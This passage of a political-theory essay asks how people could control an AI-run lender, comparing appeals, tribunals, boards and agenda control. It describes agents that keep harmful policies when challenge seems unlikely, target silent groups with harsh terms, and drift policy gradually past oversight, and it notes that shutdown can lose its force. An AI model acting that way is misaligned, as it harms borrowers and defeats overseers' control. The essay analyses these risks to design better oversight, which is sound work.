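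Pettit favours the intermediate option, institutional control. The residents might agree that urgent repairs come before decoration, and that the committee must compare several quotes before hiring anyone. The committee chooses the roofer, and the residents might have preferred a different one, but it has to choose on terms they accept.

Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, quotes two conditions from a later version of Pettit's model. A government must drop every policy that violates the norms everyone accepts, and it must not choose among the remaining policies by a process that violates those norms. The lender could not meet both conditions with only a list of forbidden policies. If five lending policies met the first condition and the agents always picked the most profitable, people would have to accept that way of choosing too. People would also need a way to revise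 the norms, and someone other than the agents would have to enforce them.

Ingham objects that a government could meet both conditions and still take a direction that nobody accepts. Suppose the woman thinks anyone who can repay should be able to borrow. The garage owner disagrees, but he thinks a local lender should support local trade. Each principle rules out ending small loans. The only norm they share is that the lender must stay solvent, and ending small loans doesn't violate that norm. A tribunal that enforced only shared norms would have to let the agents end the loans, although both people find that unacceptable.

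A change of mind can have stranger effects. Suppose the garage owner had at first accepted the woman's principle, so that the lender had to keep its small loans, and then replaced that principle with his own. Both still oppose ending the loans, but they no longer share a reason, so the lender may end them. Ingham proves that if there are at least three options, a government can respect every shared norm and avoid all backward reactions of this kind only if one citizen's norms always prevail.

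Ingham doesn't think this theorem refutes Pettit, and suspects that the ban on backward reactions is too strict. The simpler objection matters more for contestation. A student can accept the university's marking rules without accepting the mark they were given. Similarly, people can welcome a tribunal's power to enforce their shared norms without accepting the direction the lender is taking.

### Four versions of the lender

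Suppose the lender's shareholders told its agents to make a profit and have paid no attention since. Other people's options then depend on how the lender handles challenges. The table leaves out options they would have with any company, such as leaving, protesting or asking the legislature for a new law.

| Version | What people can stop | What they can start | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
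| No appeals | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Appeals against cases | A wrong refusal | A loan for one applicant | One person's result |
| Appeals that can strike down rules | The postcode penalty, or any other policy that breaks a norm | Only what a ruling orders as a remedy | The limits on what the agents may choose |
| These appeals and a human body that sets aims | Any policy | Small loans, or a service nobody has offered before | The aims as well as the limits |

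The first lender might still serve people well if its founders chose its instructions carefully. Pettit has argued that a citizens' assembly chosen by lot can be a form of popular control, because people set it up to reflect what they want. *democracy setup and control* (2007) replies that once the assembly exists, the population has no further influence on what it decides. The first lender is in the same position, because its shareholders controlled how it began but nobody controls it now.

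The second lender responds to facts about individuals. Its agents could lose every appeal over a wrong income figure without ever having to reconsider a policy.

The third comes closest to institutional control, provided the tribunal applies norms that people accept and can revise. A legislature or some other body would have to revise them, because a tribunal that only hears challenges has no authority to do so. The tribunal can forbid the postcode penalty, and the agents decide what to do instead. If it also orders the lender to offer small loans at a stated price, it has begun to set policy. Human judges would then be directing the lender, though nobody had chosen them for that job.

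The fourth version adds people whose job it is, though they wouldn't have to approve each loan. Pettit (2024) separates control over a government's constitution from control over its conduct, and allows citizens to exercise the second at arm's length or on standby. Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) gives the example of electoral commissions, which parliament trusts with decisions because politicians have too much at stake in them. A commission must follow strict guidelines that all sides have accepted, and must justify what it does. The lender's agents could work under a human board in a similar way.

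Baum and colleagues say such a board would have to write a "normative agenda". It states the purposes of the work in order of priority, what the agents may not do, the values to weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions for handing a decision back to a human. The lender's agenda might require the agents to offer loans from 200 euros upwards, forbid them to use postcodes, require them to give weight to hardship, and make them stop and ask a human if refusals in any neighbourhood rise by a tenth. The board would inspect the results and revise the agenda.

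Reasonable people would write different agendas, so Baum and colleagues still want each one to be open to challenge. People are then challenging aims that someone has set. The first three lenders, by contrast, have only an old instruction to make a profit, and nobody who would revise it after hearing a good objection.

A board can also have all these powers and use none of them. If its members meet twice a year and approve whatever the agents have summarized, they won't understand the system well enough to satisfy tracing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes another way to lose control, in which an organization keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If the lender handles wages and rent for the whole town, the board may never dare to shut it down. The board would need a fallback it had already tried, such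 as another bank that could take over the accounts within a day.

### When the lender anticipates challenges

A supporter of contestation could reply that the third lender doesn't need a board. If its agents know that a tribunal can strike down their policies, they will adopt only policies they expect to survive. People's reasons would then shape every lending policy, including those nobody contests. Pettit's newspaper editor controls articles in the same way, without rejecting many of them.

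AI agents might anticipate challenges better than ministers or managers do. Before adopting a rule, they could read every past complaint and simulate the objections of a thousand different borrowers. If the tribunal enforced the norms people accept, and the agents predicted its rulings well, a change in those norms would change the lender's policy before anyone had to appeal. In that case the lender would track those norms, which are distal reasons, as well as borrowers' payslips.

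But agents told to make a profit would respond to the expected cost of a challenge. Suppose the postcode penalty earns the lender 300,000 euros a year, and losing a case about it would cost 2 million. If the agents estimate a 10% chance of losing such a case this year, the expected cost is 200,000 euros and they keep the penalty. At 20% it is 400,000 euros, and they drop it. The neighbours' argument is equally good either way, so the agents are responding to the chance of defeat, much as the image classifier responded to the snow.

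That chance would match the strength of people's reasons if everyone with a good case appealed and won, but many don't appeal. Agents that predicted appeals accurately would learn which groups stay silent, and could give those groups the harshest terms. More capable agents would be better at finding these groups, so progress in AI doesn't remove the problem. A regulator could reduce it by checking random samples of decisions and fining the lender for every bad one, whether or not anybody complained. The agents would then have to anticipate the harm itself, but the incentive would come from inspections.

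Researchers could test how much agents adjust their policies in anticipation of complaints. They could give the same agents a simulated lending business and a tribunal, then vary the norms the tribunal applies and the number of borrowers who complain. Anticipation would look much more like control if the agents' policies followed the tribunal's norms even when few borrowers complained.

Even if the agents could predict perfectly which policies would survive a challenge, that would only narrow their options. Suppose they consider thirty policies and expect twenty to survive. Some of the twenty keep small loans and others end them. The prospect of a hearing gives the agents no reason to prefer one of the twenty to another, so they will choose according to the aim they already have. Whoever can change that aim directs the lender in a way that the challengers don't.

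### A veto without the power to propose

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed that a group with sole power to make proposals can give voters a take-it-or-leave-it choice. The voters can't hold out for the policy they want, because nobody else can offer it.

The power to veto changes helps people keep a policy they like much more than it helps them improve one they dislike. Suppose 50% of the lender's money goes into small loans. A borrowers' council thinks 30% would be right, since people also need larger loans, and the agents would prefer none. The council can veto changes but can't propose any. If the agents offer 11%, the council accepts, because that is 19 points from what it wants and the current policy is 20 points away. If the lender had started at 30%, the council could have rejected every offer and kept what it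 wanted.

Repeated proposals can make matters worse. Suppose three neighbourhoods share discounts worth 90,000 euros a year, and at least two of them must approve any change.

| Proposal | North | South | East | Lender keeps | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | North and South |
| Second | 36 | 0 | 10 | 44 | North and East |
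| Third | 0 | 5 | 15 | 70 | South and East |

A majority gains at each step, yet all three neighbourhoods end up with less than they had. Voters can't always prevent this by looking ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that in many settings, including disputes over how to divide money, someone who can keep making proposals gets her favourite outcome even if the voters foresee where her proposals lead and she can't commit herself to any later one.

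Uncertainty weakens voters further. Lupia (1992) identified conditions under which voters with any uncertainty about a proposal must choose between the current policy and the proposer's favourite. Both may be far from what any voter wants, and the winner may not be the option that fully informed voters would have chosen. The lender's agents will nearly always know more about a lending policy than the people judging it.

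These results apply only partly to contestation. They concern voters who pick whatever they prefer, while a tribunal applies norms. An individual right is also stronger than one vote among three. If each neighbourhood could have blocked a proposal that took away its discount, all three proposals would have failed. But such a right protects only what a norm entitles people to, and the neighbourhoods may not have been entitled to their discounts.

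Slow drift is a problem even for a tribunal with strong norms. Suppose the lender's smallest loan is 100 euros, and the agents raise that minimum by 2% a week. The first increase is 2 euros, and nobody would go to court over it. After 106 weeks the minimum is about 816 euros, so the woman can't borrow 800. Each increase has a respectable reason, such as the cost of servicing the loans, and no single decision ends small loans.

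Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group, with a good reason each time. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head regards mentoring as a duty and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

A tribunal could deal with some drift by comparing the current policy with the one in force two years earlier, but somebody would have to decide what to compare. The minimum loan is an obvious choice only to people who already think small loans matter. A board that had made small loans an aim could tell the agents to report any fall in the number of small loans, which is the sort of trigger Baum and colleagues recommend.

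Giving people the power to propose policies would answer the objection more directly. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that ordinary citizens in Pettit's account lack the resources to match legislators, and that they should be able to affect legislation more directly as well as check officials. Similarly, the lender could be required to hold a vote on any policy that 500 borrowers had requested. This would give borrowers a real share in directing the lender. It would also go beyond contestation, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes as backward-looking.

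### Who should direct the lender

Tracking can't determine who ought to have this power. A lender whose agents responded to every good reason, whoever had it, might treat people very well without anyone being in charge. Veluwenkamp raises a version of this problem for theories on which a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons belong to someone in a particular role, such as a supervisor with duties to her students. Applying that answer to the lender requires first deciding who has the role.

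The shareholders have the most obvious claim, because the agents invest their money and act on their behalf. Markell's argument about involvement also supports their claim more readily than the customers'. But ownership doesn't justify every aim, and a legislature can limit what owners pursue.

More people can have a right to contest what the lender does than a right to direct it. The lender affects an enormous number of people, including the garage owner and rival lenders who would be glad to see the business fail. A rival should certainly be able to object if the agents spread false rumours about it, but it would be odd to give a rival a vote on lending policy. A challenger, unlike a voter, has to give a good reason, and the person who hears it can reject a bad one.

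*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public or the relevant stakeholders have a legitimate interest in influencing decisions throughout the development of AI systems, especially where the stakes are high. It treats a democratic process as a prerequisite for meaningful control. It leaves open who the stakeholders are, how much weight each should have, and how to learn what non-experts want when a decision is technical, and the lender would face these questions before holding its first vote.

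*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines whether democratic control of an AI system's values can be justified as a way to prevent wrongful coercion. Anyone who argues that it can has to show that the system's rules can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that leaving the rules to experts couldn't prevent the wrong. The lender's refusal may not have coerced the woman, just as it may not count as interference on Pettit's definition. Even if it coerced her, experts might prevent the wrong without a vote by giving her a strong right of appeal.

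Her claim gets stronger as the lender becomes harder to avoid. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* argues that a state's power over its people must not dominate them, and that of three approaches based on people's will, only control ensures this. The argument concerns states, which hold a monopoly of power over their residents. One lender among twenty has no such monopoly, but a lender that has replaced the town's last bank, and whose score every landlord demands, is somewhat closer to having one.

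Owners wouldn't always lose by sharing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party can gain control without another losing it, and that several can lose it at once. If the agents' policy becomes too complicated for anyone to follow, the shareholders and the borrowers both lose control, and a hearing that forces the agents to explain the policy helps both. But when the decision is whether to keep loans that lose money, one side can gain only if the other loses.

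For an ordinary private lender, the most defensible arrangement is for the owners to set its aims, the legislature to set its limits, and anyone affected to be able to contest its decisions and rules. In a credit union, the members should set the aims. If the lender is the only one in town, the public has a good case for setting some of the aims too, just as governments require postal services to deliver to remote villages.

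None of this works if the owners have stopped watching what the lender does. A regulator could require, as a condition of the lender's licence, that named people set its aims, and could question them once a year about the policy the agents are following. If none of them could explain it, the regulator would appoint administrators, as it might for a failing bank, and the woman could ask the administrators to bring back small loans.
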